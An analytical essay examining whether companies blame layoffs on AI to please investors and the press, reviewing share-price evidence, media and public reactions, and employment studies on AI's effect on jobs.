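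The explanation may still have mattered, because the savings are worth that much only if the business can cope without 40% of its staff. Dorsey's account of AI tools gave investors a reason to think it could. If he had said only that Block was overstaffed, some might have asked why its earlier rounds of cuts had not fixed the problem. It is unclear how much of the 24% came from this reassurance.

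Deerfield Green also reports that Meta's shares climbed on news of a planned 20% staff cut tied to spending on AI. Investors heard that the layoffs would help pay for AI, not that AI was doing the workers' jobs. They may simply have welcomed lower costs at a company whose spending worried them.

### CNBC's count of 23 companies

Three months after Block's jump, CNBC published a count that seemed to show the opposite. Its reporter Liz Napolitano looked at 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI and compared their share prices on May 15, 2026 with those on the day each announced its cuts. According to Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026), 13 of them were trading lower, down by around 25% on average. Nike was down about 35%, Salesforce 32% and Fiverr 54%.

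Thirteen of the 23 shares fell, which is hardly more than half. If each share had an even chance of rising or falling, 13 or more would fall about 34% of the time. The average fall of 25% leaves out the companies whose shares rose. If the other ten had gained more than 32.5% on average, an investor who put the same amount into all 23 would have made money.

The periods are also long and unequal, covering four months for Nike, which announced its cuts in January 2026, and eight for Salesforce, which announced its cuts in September 2025. A share that typically moves 2% a day will drift about 26% up or down over eight months through ordinary daily changes alone, which would hide any effect of a sentence about AI. Nike's layoff affected nearly 800 distribution workers, about 1% of its staff, and the company was also struggling with tariffs. Salesforce fell during a broad slump in software shares,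 which investors were selling partly because they feared competition from AI.

Napolitano's count has no market benchmark either. Adding one would probably make the companies look worse, because the market was reaching record highs at the time, according to Market Briefs. Some of the ten companies that gained will have gained less than the index. But a fair benchmark would also have to include the industry, and that would make Salesforce look better.

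Market Briefs describes all 23 companies as members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, but gives Fiverr as an example. Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, is a much smaller company based in Israel and is not in the index. It may have been an extra example from outside the 23. If it was one of them, removing it leaves 12 decliners out of 22, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 42% of the time.

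*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026), a paper on how vaguely people use the term AI, nevertheless calls the count a "study" and cites the 56% to argue that AI layoffs have brought no measurable benefit to share prices. The figure does count against the simple idea that a company can raise its share price for months by blaming AI. But it can't show that the explanation hurt these companies, or that another one would have served them better.

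### Goldman Sachs and the Pittsburgh study

In late 2025, analysts at Goldman Sachs came closer to a proper test by linking layoff announcements to companies' accounts and share prices. Clifford (2025) reported in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that the recent increase in announcements came mainly from companies giving what the analysts called benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation and new technology. Investors used to welcome layoffs of this kind, but this time the companies' shares fell by an average of 2%, and those of companies that cited restructuring fell further.

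The analysts' main explanation was that investors didn't believe the companies. Investment, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the companies announcing layoffs than at others in the same industries, and profits had grown more slowly. The analysts suggested that the companies might really have made the cuts to offset higher interest bills and falling profitability.

This is some of the better support for Kratsios's claim about cause, because it comes from company accounts, not from what executives chose to say. But a company that borrows heavily to build data centers will also show fast growth in investment, debt and interest costs, and its profits may suffer for a while. Some of the companies could therefore have been cutting jobs to pay for AI, which Kratsios's claim doesn't cover. Goldman's category of benign reasons also includes automation of every kind, not just AI.

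A fall of 2% also doesn't show that the benign explanation failed. If the same companies had admitted to rising interest costs and weak profits, their shares might have fallen by 5%. Investors reacted worse when companies cited restructuring, which is weak evidence that citing technology limited the fall, but the companies that cited restructuring may also have been in worse shape.

In a larger study that appeared in 2026, Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and three colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed US companies over five years. Ma explained in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and that more than half were negative or near zero. He named Block as an exception. The team's wider project tracks attitudes to AI at more than 3,200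 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, but its share-price evidence comes from the much smaller number of announcements.

Ma thinks the reaction was muted because AI layoffs have hidden drawbacks. Employees who fear for their jobs become hostile to AI, and his team found that companies where employees felt negative about AI tended to be less productive. Investors may have foreseen this, but the average reaction could be near zero for other reasons. Investors may no longer treat the AI explanation as a signal, as in the last row of the illustration. Or they may believe the companies and still expect no lasting gain. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told CNBC that if every company uses AI to cut costs, the advantage cancels out, presumably because competition passes the savings on to customers. In that case, a company's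 share price might not move even if its AI explanation were true.

Farber and Hallock also found an average share-price reaction near zero for layoffs of every kind in the 1990s. By that comparison, investors in Ma's study treated AI layoffs like any others. Because the 1990s data are more than 25 years old, it would be fairer to compare AI layoffs with recent ones that companies explained in other ways, but neither Clifford nor Ma reports such a comparison. A study that did so would match each AI layoff with another of similar size in the same industry, at a company with similar recent profits, and exclude any announced alongside financial results. With 200 layoffs in each group and reactions as varied as in the 1990s, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' average reactions would be about one percentage point. Challenger has counted more than 200,000 job cuts that employers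 blame on AI, but a few very large employers account for much of that total, so there may not yet be 200 suitable announcements.

With simulated investors, researchers can change only the announcement and keep everything else the same, which makes for a cleaner comparison. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), AI models acting as traders read a layoff notice that either gave only the facts or also included an explanation. Traders based on Mistral, one of three model families tested, bought in 21 of 150 decisions after the factual notice and in 112 of 150 after the one with an explanation. The other two families showed no clear difference. The experiment compared an explanation with none, so it can't show whether citing AI works better than citing weak demand. It does show that the same explanation can affect some traders much more than others, which would make an average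 across investors hard to interpret.

### What executives expect

Kratsios could be right about executives' motive even if the AI explanation never raised a share price. They choose their explanation before they see how the market reacts, so they may have blamed AI because they expected it to help the share price.

Companies have had reason to expect a reward. Block's large share price jump was widely known in business, while the 13 companies whose shares fell were identified as a group only through a reporter's count. Clifford quotes Fortune writer Geoff Colvin as saying that among chief executives of the largest US companies, "having fewer employees is becoming a badge of honor." Ma writes in Fortune that managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to make their companies more valuable. He also found that companies announced AI layoffs more often as they announced AI investments more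 often, which he attributes to pressure on managers to show a return on the money.

Others think executives cite AI merely to avoid giving a worse explanation. Peter Cohan, a professor at Babson College, called AI "the least bad reason companies can use", according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were presenting layoffs as good news to hide past overhiring, Fortune (2026) reported. In the same article, Martha Gimbel of Yale University's Budget Lab suggested that blaming AI lets companies avoid telling investors about their trouble with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy. This motive is easier to believe than the hope of a share-price jump like Block's, because it doesn't require executives to be wrong about the market. The older research found that investors reacted worst to layoffs blamed on weak demand, which is enough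 reason for executives to prefer almost any other explanation.

Some of the evidence for a financial motive is weaker than it looks. AI Productivity and Deerfield Green point out that AI-related shares have produced about 75% of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. But most of those gains went to companies that sell chips, computing power and AI services, so they don't show that investors would reward a retailer or a bank for mentioning AI in a layoff announcement. Deerfield Green also cites a finding that 79% of US chief executives fear losing their jobs within two years if they can't show measurable gains from AI. That is more relevant, but it suggests they may be trying to impress their boards, which would give them a reason to credit AI for a layoff even if the share price didn't move.

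Cohan, Gimbel and Oxford Economics are all outsiders inferring what executives think. Executives' own behavior is another source of evidence. If they blame AI mainly to please investors, they should do it less once investors stop rewarding it. Companies did attribute fewer cuts to AI from August to October 2026, after a spring and summer of discouraging reports about share prices, but that may only reflect the fall in technology layoffs. Dorsey made his announcement in a shareholder letter, so he plainly thought investors would want to hear about AI, but he would have thought so whether or not he believed the explanation.

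## How the press and the public receive the AI explanation

Kratsios was talking about the press, not the stock market. A company that would have cut the jobs anyway could say that sales were weak, it had hired too many people, its managers had made mistakes, or it wanted to spend less. The AI explanation could therefore get a bad reception and still "play better" than these alternatives. Nobody appears to have compared press coverage of similar layoffs that companies explained in different ways, so the evidence is indirect.

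### How journalists treat the explanations

Blaming layoffs on the economy instead of AI has gone badly for some profitable companies. Commetric, a company that analyzes media coverage for businesses, looked at technology layoffs that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had blamed on economic conditions, and found that many reporters contrasted this explanation with the companies' near-record profits. Microsoft, for example, was dismissing people as its market value reached $3 trillion. A company in that position sounds more consistent if it says that AI lets it do the same work with fewer people. But Commetric's finding doesn't show that journalists would have been less critical if the companies had blamed AI.

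Journalists have often doubted the AI explanation too. Bloomberg reported suspicions of AI washing within days of Block's announcement. Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* quotes Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who called AI a "very investor-friendly message", much more so than "the business is ailing". Her comparison is nearly the same as Kratsios's, but she had investors in mind, and readers learn from it to treat the message as a sales pitch.

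A company can also get bad press when people believe its AI explanation. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet services company Cloudflare, laid off 1,000 employees in early May 2026 and said that the company had to rely on AI to maintain the quality of its service. He also wrote of "measurers", people in jobs such as middle management, finance and internal auditing. Many critics called him insensitive, according to IBTimes UK's *New Survey Reveals Most Workers Expect AI to Eliminate Jobs*. They objected mainly to the word "measurers", but the AI explanation led him to it, since a chief executive who blames weak sales doesn't have to say whose work the company can do without.

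### Attention on X

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) appears to show that the employers' perspective gets far more attention than the workers'. The study covers 763 posts on X, collected from May 20 to 27, 2026. It divides them into "capital" posts, which stress opportunity and productivity, and "labour" posts, which stress job losses and harm to workers.

Bose classified some posts by the search phrase used to find them, so "AI productivity gains" counted as capital and "AI took my job" as labour. Bose classified others by the account that posted them, choosing ten capital accounts, including those of Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and ten labour accounts, mostly journalists and critics of the technology industry. Each post's score was its likes, plus twice its reposts, plus one and a half times its quotes (reposts with a comment added).

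| Sample | Posts | Average capital score divided by average labour score |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search on X | 392 | 1.09 |
| Named accounts on X | 96 | 3.12 |
| Combined and expanded X sample | 763 | 4.18 |
| Reddit forums | 647 | 0.98 |

Capital posts did much better only in the samples that included named accounts, with no significant difference in the keyword search or on Reddit. Bose plausibly blames the keyword result on spam and irrelevant posts, but the sample of named accounts has a worse problem.

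Its 96 posts seem to come from three people. The average follower count behind the labour posts was exactly 725,000, which is the count Bose gives for the journalist Trung Phan. He had the most followers in the labour group, so all 35 labour posts must be his. The average for the 61 capital posts matches what 49 posts by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 by Altman would produce. The result for the 96 posts therefore mostly shows that two famous executives get more engagement than one journalist. The larger combined sample may be less lopsided because it added more posts from named accounts.

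Bose tried to correct for audience size, since the capital accounts averaged 9.3 times as many followers, and still found a ratio of 2.69. But the result depends almost entirely on the choice of correction. Bose divided each score by the logarithm of the follower count, which amounts to assuming that 9.3 times as many followers should bring only about 17% more engagement. If we divide by the follower count itself, Phan's posts did about three times as well as the executives', though that probably overcorrects, since large accounts usually get less engagement per follower.

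Even a sound result of this kind would measure attention, which can be hostile. Capital posts in the named-account sample drew 23 times as many replies as labour posts, but people reply to argue as well as to agree. They also quote posts to mock them, and quotes raised a post's score. The sample also isn't limited to posts about layoffs. Any post from a chosen account qualified if it contained a keyword about AI or layoffs, so a post by Pichai could have been announcing a new product. Bose did not compare AI with other reasons for layoffs, so the study can't show which reason the public prefers.

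### Experiments on the reasons for layoffs

An experiment could test Kratsios's claim fairly directly. Researchers would write a news story about a layoff at Marlow, the invented software company, and randomly assign each reader a version that blames AI, weak sales, overhiring or cost-cutting. Readers would rate the company. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, about 400 readers per version would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points. No published experiment seems to compare blaming AI with blaming these other causes, but some research comes close.

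The most closely related study is *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring* (Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers nine experiments with 5,568 participants in total, 29,045 reactions to layoffs in an online community, and 1,261 layoff announcements in the European Union. People reacted more negatively when companies laid off workers to move jobs abroad than when they did so for other reasons, such as automation. The researchers attribute this to a breach of an unwritten social contract under which companies should support the society they belong to. The reaction was stronger when the company was domestic and when the workers were in the participants' own country.

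Knowledge at Wharton's *Outsourcing vs. Offshoring*, a summary of this research, reports that people regard automating a plant as inevitable or at least excusable. A company moving work to a cheaper country would therefore have a good reason to talk about AI instead. This is a version of the motive Kratsios described, though he didn't mention offshoring. However, the main result doesn't show whether people excuse automation more readily than weak sales or overhiring, and they may be more forgiving of a factory robot than of software that takes over office jobs like their own.

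Evidence on customers' behavior points weakly the other way. In *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs*, Landsman and Stremersch studied 205 layoffs by 20 car brands in nine countries between 2000 and 2015. They estimated what each brand would have sold without the announcement by using countries where it had announced no layoffs as a comparison and adjusting for changes in production. Sales in the following year averaged 8.7% below that estimate. The shortfall was 7.9% when the company cited falling demand and 9.9% when it gave only other reasons, such as efficiency. They suggest that customers may consider falling demand a better justification than the pursuit of profit.

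If that result applied to AI, companies would lose more customers by claiming efficiency than by admitting weak sales. But the difference is only two percentage points, and it reverses in a simple before-and-after comparison, in which sales fell by 7.1% after layoff announcements that cited demand and by 5.8% after the others. The reversal is unsurprising, because companies that blame falling demand usually do face it, but it means the result depends on how well the model estimates what sales would have been without the layoffs. Landsman and Stremersch call their comparison of layoff types exploratory. Their data also end years before employers began to blame AI for office layoffs.

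An executive might hope that people will blame the technology instead of the person in charge. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports laboratory evidence of something similar. Participants were more lenient toward people who had delegated a task to a machine, but not toward those who had delegated it to another person. But a layoff is a weak parallel. Jack Dorsey decided to dismiss 4,000 people himself, rather than letting software decide, and wrote at length about his reasons.

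Remaining employees think less of a company after a layoff. On Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers, current employees' ratings drop by 0.16 stars out of five and take more than two years to recover, according to Glassdoor's *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow*. A well-chosen explanation might reduce this damage, but Glassdoor did not compare layoffs by the reason given.

### What Americans think about AI and jobs

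Recent polls suggest that the public is unlikely to find AI a comforting explanation for layoffs. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. In August, a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 people, cited by Axios, found that 61% believed AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, while 21% expected more. In June, 73% of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

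People are less pessimistic about their own jobs. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, reported in June on a Reuters/Ipsos poll about the risk to people's households. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete. Reported fear therefore ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters, depending on whether the question is about respondents' own jobs, their households or the whole country.

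Opinion was also getting worse. Saad's 27% was up seven percentage points in a year. Gallup (2026), in its research with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, and that fewer trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in October an index based on a survey of over 7,300 adults put overall sentiment about AI at 42 out of 100. People expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. The public may therefore believe a company that says AI has made it more efficient, but still resent it for the job losses.

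None of these polls measured reactions to a company's explanation. A Harris Poll survey for INTOO, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, came closer. Stagwell, the marketing group that owns Harris, reported that 69% of employees agreed that "AI layoffs" are just an excuse for cost-cutting. *The Majority of Employees See ‘AI Layoffs’ As an Excuse* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) described the results on January 9, 2026, about seven months before Kratsios's remark made the news. Most employees thus seem to have already shared his suspicion. The wording may have inflated the figure, since people tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them.

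If most employees think AI is an excuse, it can't be a very persuasive one. But a company might still hesitate to admit a mistake, because 76% of employees in the same survey believed better management could have avoided most recent layoffs. A chief executive who admits to overhiring confirms that belief. The survey doesn't show whether employees would resent this more than an AI explanation they probably wouldn't believe.

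Employers may also give the people they dismiss a different explanation from the one they give the public. In a survey of 100 laid-off workers, Resume Genius's *AI Layoffs Report* found that employers who explained the layoffs most often cited cost-cutting, at 37%. Twenty-two respondents said their employer had told them that automation had replaced them, and another 31 suspected that AI was involved. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports that when Gallup asked laid-off workers for the primary reason, only 1% named AI or automation. The gap is partly due to the questions, because AI can play a role in a layoff without being the main reason. Resume Genius's sample is also too small to support broad conclusions about laid-off workers.

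### Executives become more careful

By the summer of 2026, some executives were going out of their way to say that AI had not replaced the people they were laying off. The Axios review of August 20 gives three main examples:

- Kruti Patel Goyal, the chief executive of Etsy, said that 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", but that AI was changing the skills the company needed.
- Jack Conte, who runs Patreon, a service through which fans pay artists and writers, said he had not cut 20% of its staff in the belief that AI could replace humans. He also said that AI had "fundamentally transformed" how Patreon operates.
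- Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, said that the 4,800 roles the company eliminated in July were "not being replaced by AI", but that AI was changing how work gets done.

Three months earlier, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had cut about 700 jobs while its chief executive outlined plans for smaller, "AI-native" teams. Axios contrasted the new caution with earlier boasts from Klarna and Salesforce about how much labor AI could replace. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, told Axios that a reputation for working hard to replace employees with software could "taint a company with a really negative perception".

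The denials about these three layoffs may be true, but they are also evidence that some leaders now consider the AI explanation harmful. A company that cut jobs for other reasons has little reason to publicly deny that AI was the cause unless it expects people to suspect AI and thinks the suspicion would hurt it. Etsy's spokesperson more or less confirmed this when explaining why the company had chosen its words so carefully.

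Executives may have blamed AI in 2025 and early 2026 because doing so earned them good press, then found that the benefit had faded by the time Kratsios's remark made the news in August. His claim about motive could therefore be right about many of the layoffs he had in mind but already out of date for new ones. However, three companies picked by a reporter aren't enough to establish a general change, and Andy Jassy had already said in October 2025 that Amazon's layoffs were not really driven by AI.

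Employers attributed few cuts to AI in Challenger's monthly counts from August to October, which could reflect bad publicity making them avoid the AI explanation. But the monthly figure more than doubled in November, even without Procter & Gamble's probable share. If employers had been avoiding the explanation, some had stopped by then.

Procter & Gamble cited AI for job cuts even though it sells soap and diapers to the same public that fears for its jobs, which suggests the explanation had not become too unpopular to use. But the company named AI as only one of several reasons, a much milder explanation than Dorsey's in February. Dorsey's own company, Block, was more discreet in November, when it left AI out of its message to staff about further cuts. Executives may be changing how they use the explanation more than whether they use it.

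### One explanation, several audiences

How well the AI explanation is received depends on the audience. Investors, as Axios pointed out, want evidence that a company's spending on AI is paying off, while employees don't want to hear that their managers are thinking of replacing them. Customers may dislike layoffs made for efficiency more than layoffs made because sales fell, if car buyers are any guide. The hiring managers who said AI "plays better with stakeholders" didn't distinguish between these groups.

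The press carries a message meant for one group to all the others. A chief executive can impress a business reporter with a plan for smaller teams, but the company's staff will read the same article. Gartner's *A CCO’s Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* advises chief communications officers to challenge efforts to overstate AI's role in layoffs and to keep messages consistent inside and outside the company. Axios's advisers warned that internal messages leak and that employees follow what executives tell investors.

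This may be why so many executives prefer vague wording. Saying that AI "is changing how work gets done" lets investors expect savings while employees can still hope the company will retrain them.

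## What employment data show about AI and job losses

Payroll records show how many people a company employed before and after a layoff, so economists can use them, along with job postings and unemployment claims, to look for AI's effect on employment without relying on the reasons executives give. But most of these records cover large groups of workers, while Kratsios was talking about layoffs at particular companies.

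Employment records show that companies have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, but show little sign of widespread layoffs due to AI. Economists still disagree about how much AI contributed to the fall in hiring, because interest rates rose steeply just before ChatGPT appeared.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs

Researchers usually begin by estimating each occupation's AI exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or assist with. Many use ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which cover thousands of tasks in a Labor Department database. In one version of these ratings, computer and mathematical occupations average 0.74 and construction occupations average 0.07. A high score doesn't mean that employers are using AI for the work, or that AI would replace workers rather than make them more productive.

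Researchers then compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after AI spread, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a city had 1,000 bookkeepers and 1,000 electricians in 2022.

| | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers (more exposed) | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |
| Electricians (less exposed) | 1,000 | 1,030 | +30 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −80 |

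The estimated effect of AI is (950 − 1,000) − (1,030 − 1,000) = −80 jobs. This loss is larger than the 50 bookkeeping jobs that disappeared, because the method assumes that bookkeeping would have grown by 30 jobs without AI, as electrical work did.

The method's weak point is this assumption that employment in the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. If higher interest rates would have reduced the number of bookkeepers to 970 even without AI, then AI eliminated only 20 jobs, and the calculation overstates its effect by 60. Researchers therefore check whether employment in the two groups moved together in earlier years, and if it didn't, the estimate is suspect.

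### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. The latest version, from August 2026, covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

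Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. The economists therefore see no widespread job displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

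Two details point toward AI as a cause. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, but the same pattern did not appear where people use it more as an assistant. The fall was also steepest in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, where young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%.

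But the 19% figure probably doesn't apply to the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percentage points for young workers in the ADP data, but only two points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. ADP's sample leans toward large firms, so some young people may have found similar work at smaller employers outside the sample.

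Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, they add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring had come to depend more on the choice of method.

### How employment falls without layoffs

A workforce shrinks when more people leave than join, even if the company dismisses nobody. Suppose 140 of the 700 support staff at Marlow, the invented software company, quit or retire each year, and Marlow normally hires 140 replacements. If AI lets it manage with 40 new hires, the department will have 600 people a year later. If Marlow instead hires no one and a fifth of the remaining staff leave each year, the department will lose about 400 people in four years. Current employees may hardly notice the change, but people looking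 for their first job will find fewer openings.

The ADP data fit this pattern. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between the two groups comes from hiring.

This finding gives Kratsios some support. If companies typically respond to AI by hiring fewer people, an employer that blames AI for thousands of layoffs at once is claiming something unusual. But the finding is weaker evidence about layoffs than it seems, because it counts workers who quit along with those who were laid off. Workers tend to stay in their jobs when few companies are hiring, so a fall in quitting could hide a rise in layoffs.

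Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence in California unemployment insurance claims of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Many of the technology companies that have blamed AI for layoffs are in California, so an effect there might not show up in a national average.

### Firms that adopted an AI coding assistant

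A study can better test whether AI causes job losses by observing which firms bought it. But firms choose when to buy AI, and early buyers differ from other firms. In November, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found a way to address this problem in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They tracked the use of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers programmers' questions, at 5,414 large firms that together employ 38% of US programmers.

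All the firms already stored their code with GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, and met regularly to review their contracts. The review dates were set before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Buying new software at a large firm involves lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers. They were already meeting for the contract review, so firms with early review dates tended to adopt Copilot sooner. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted it than firms still waiting for theirs. The review dates had little to do with how each firm's business was going, which makes the comparison fairer.

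A year after their reviews, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers than firms not yet reviewed. Only some of them had bought Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must have been larger. The researchers estimated a 29% drop at those firms, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to about 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. Technical workers left at the same rate as before, and the total number of technical staff stayed about the same over the first year.

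Two checks support the method. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch had no effect on the hiring of staff such as accountants. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but a finding that the product reduces junior hiring is not good publicity for the company.

Raymond and Dillon also show that simpler comparisons can badly mislead. They compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release. The buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the other firms, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. The buyers had hired unusually heavily in 2021, which enlarged their workforces and made their later hiring look weak. As a result, the same firms could be used to argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

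Other research on AI and company size may have this problem. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports no large-scale drop in headcounts through 2025, but it compares firms at different levels of AI adoption without a similar correction for how they differ.

### The dispute over interest rates and timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Borrowing became more expensive as technology companies were ending their pandemic hiring spree. An economist who compares jobs before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can easily mistake the effects of these changes for the effects of AI.

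In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (January 2026, revised in October), Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues used unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that workers in each occupation would be claiming benefits. Workers in AI-exposed occupations normally face a much lower risk than those in jobs such as construction, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off instead of climbing faster.

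The shrinking advantage also tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In a statistical model that left out interest rates, AI exposure seemed to have a large effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's launch. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers changed the model to let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates.

Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT existed, graduates from 2021 and 2022 were already less successful than earlier classes at getting jobs highly exposed to AI. They also cite research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that job postings in exposed occupations fell before ChatGPT, and that they fell by similar amounts for junior and senior roles. If AI mainly threatened beginners, junior postings should have fallen more.

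In February, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but poorly explain the especially large fall in entry-level hiring. Their August paper tests this by comparing occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates. It makes similar comparisons for remote work and education. The table shows the employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI.

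| What the comparison holds equal | Gap, in percentage points | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Allowing for interest rates barely changes the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, which has little AI exposure. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity is based on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work, especially at software companies that depended on low-interest borrowing.

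Education matters more, because the gap falls by half when occupations with similar shares of graduates are compared, and the estimate is then too uncertain to rule out no gap at all. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The data can't show which explanation is right.

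The Stanford economists have a better answer to the objection that young workers' later losses were only the end of a pandemic boom. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic and then declined, but by November 2022 they were back at about their 2018–2019 position relative to other jobs. If the end of the boom were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped there. It continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates stopped rising and then fell.

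Both groups could be largely right, because they measured different things. Unemployment claims mostly come from people who have lost a job, and young people who never got one usually can't claim. Higher interest rates could have caused the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, and AI could have contributed to the continuing shortage of entry-level jobs. ChatGPT can't have started a decline that began before its release, but AI could still have deepened or prolonged it.

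Data from GitHub's customers suggest that both the economy and AI reduced hiring. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 to wider economic conditions. At firms that never bought Copilot, average monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Copilot also reduced hiring at firms that adopted it, in a comparison where interest rates affected both groups of firms.

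### What national figures show

National data from 2026 show no broad loss of jobs to AI. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale University's Budget Lab, in an October 14 update, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations had not clearly changed with AI's arrival either.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined the summer of 2026, when many executives had expected new graduates to struggle. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one were counted as unemployed. The study relies on a monthly household survey that includes few recent graduates,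 so it could have missed a moderate effect.

This result conflicts less with the 19% shortfall than it seems to. In the ADP data, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in occupations less exposed to AI made up for most of the losses. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead still counts as employed, though AI may have kept them out of the career they wanted.

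Labor market specialists have reached similar conclusions. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that "we are not seeing that in the labor data", referring to the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse. The article gives no figures from her. Jed Kolko, a former under secretary at the Commerce Department, discussed AI's effect on jobs in July on the EconoFact podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026). According to the episode's summary, AI's effects are already visible in share prices, investment and electricity demand, but hardly in labor markets, "at least not yet".

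Both sides of the debate can cite the jobs report for November 2026. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the United States lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4.0%. The rate fell because people left the workforce, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year.

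The loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs in November is poor evidence that AI is destroying work. Government employment fell by 12,000, while private employers added 6,000 jobs. Two of the larger losses were in leisure and hospitality (31,000) and in transportation and warehousing (13,000), where office software can do little of the work. Monthly changes in 2026 also ranged widely, from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

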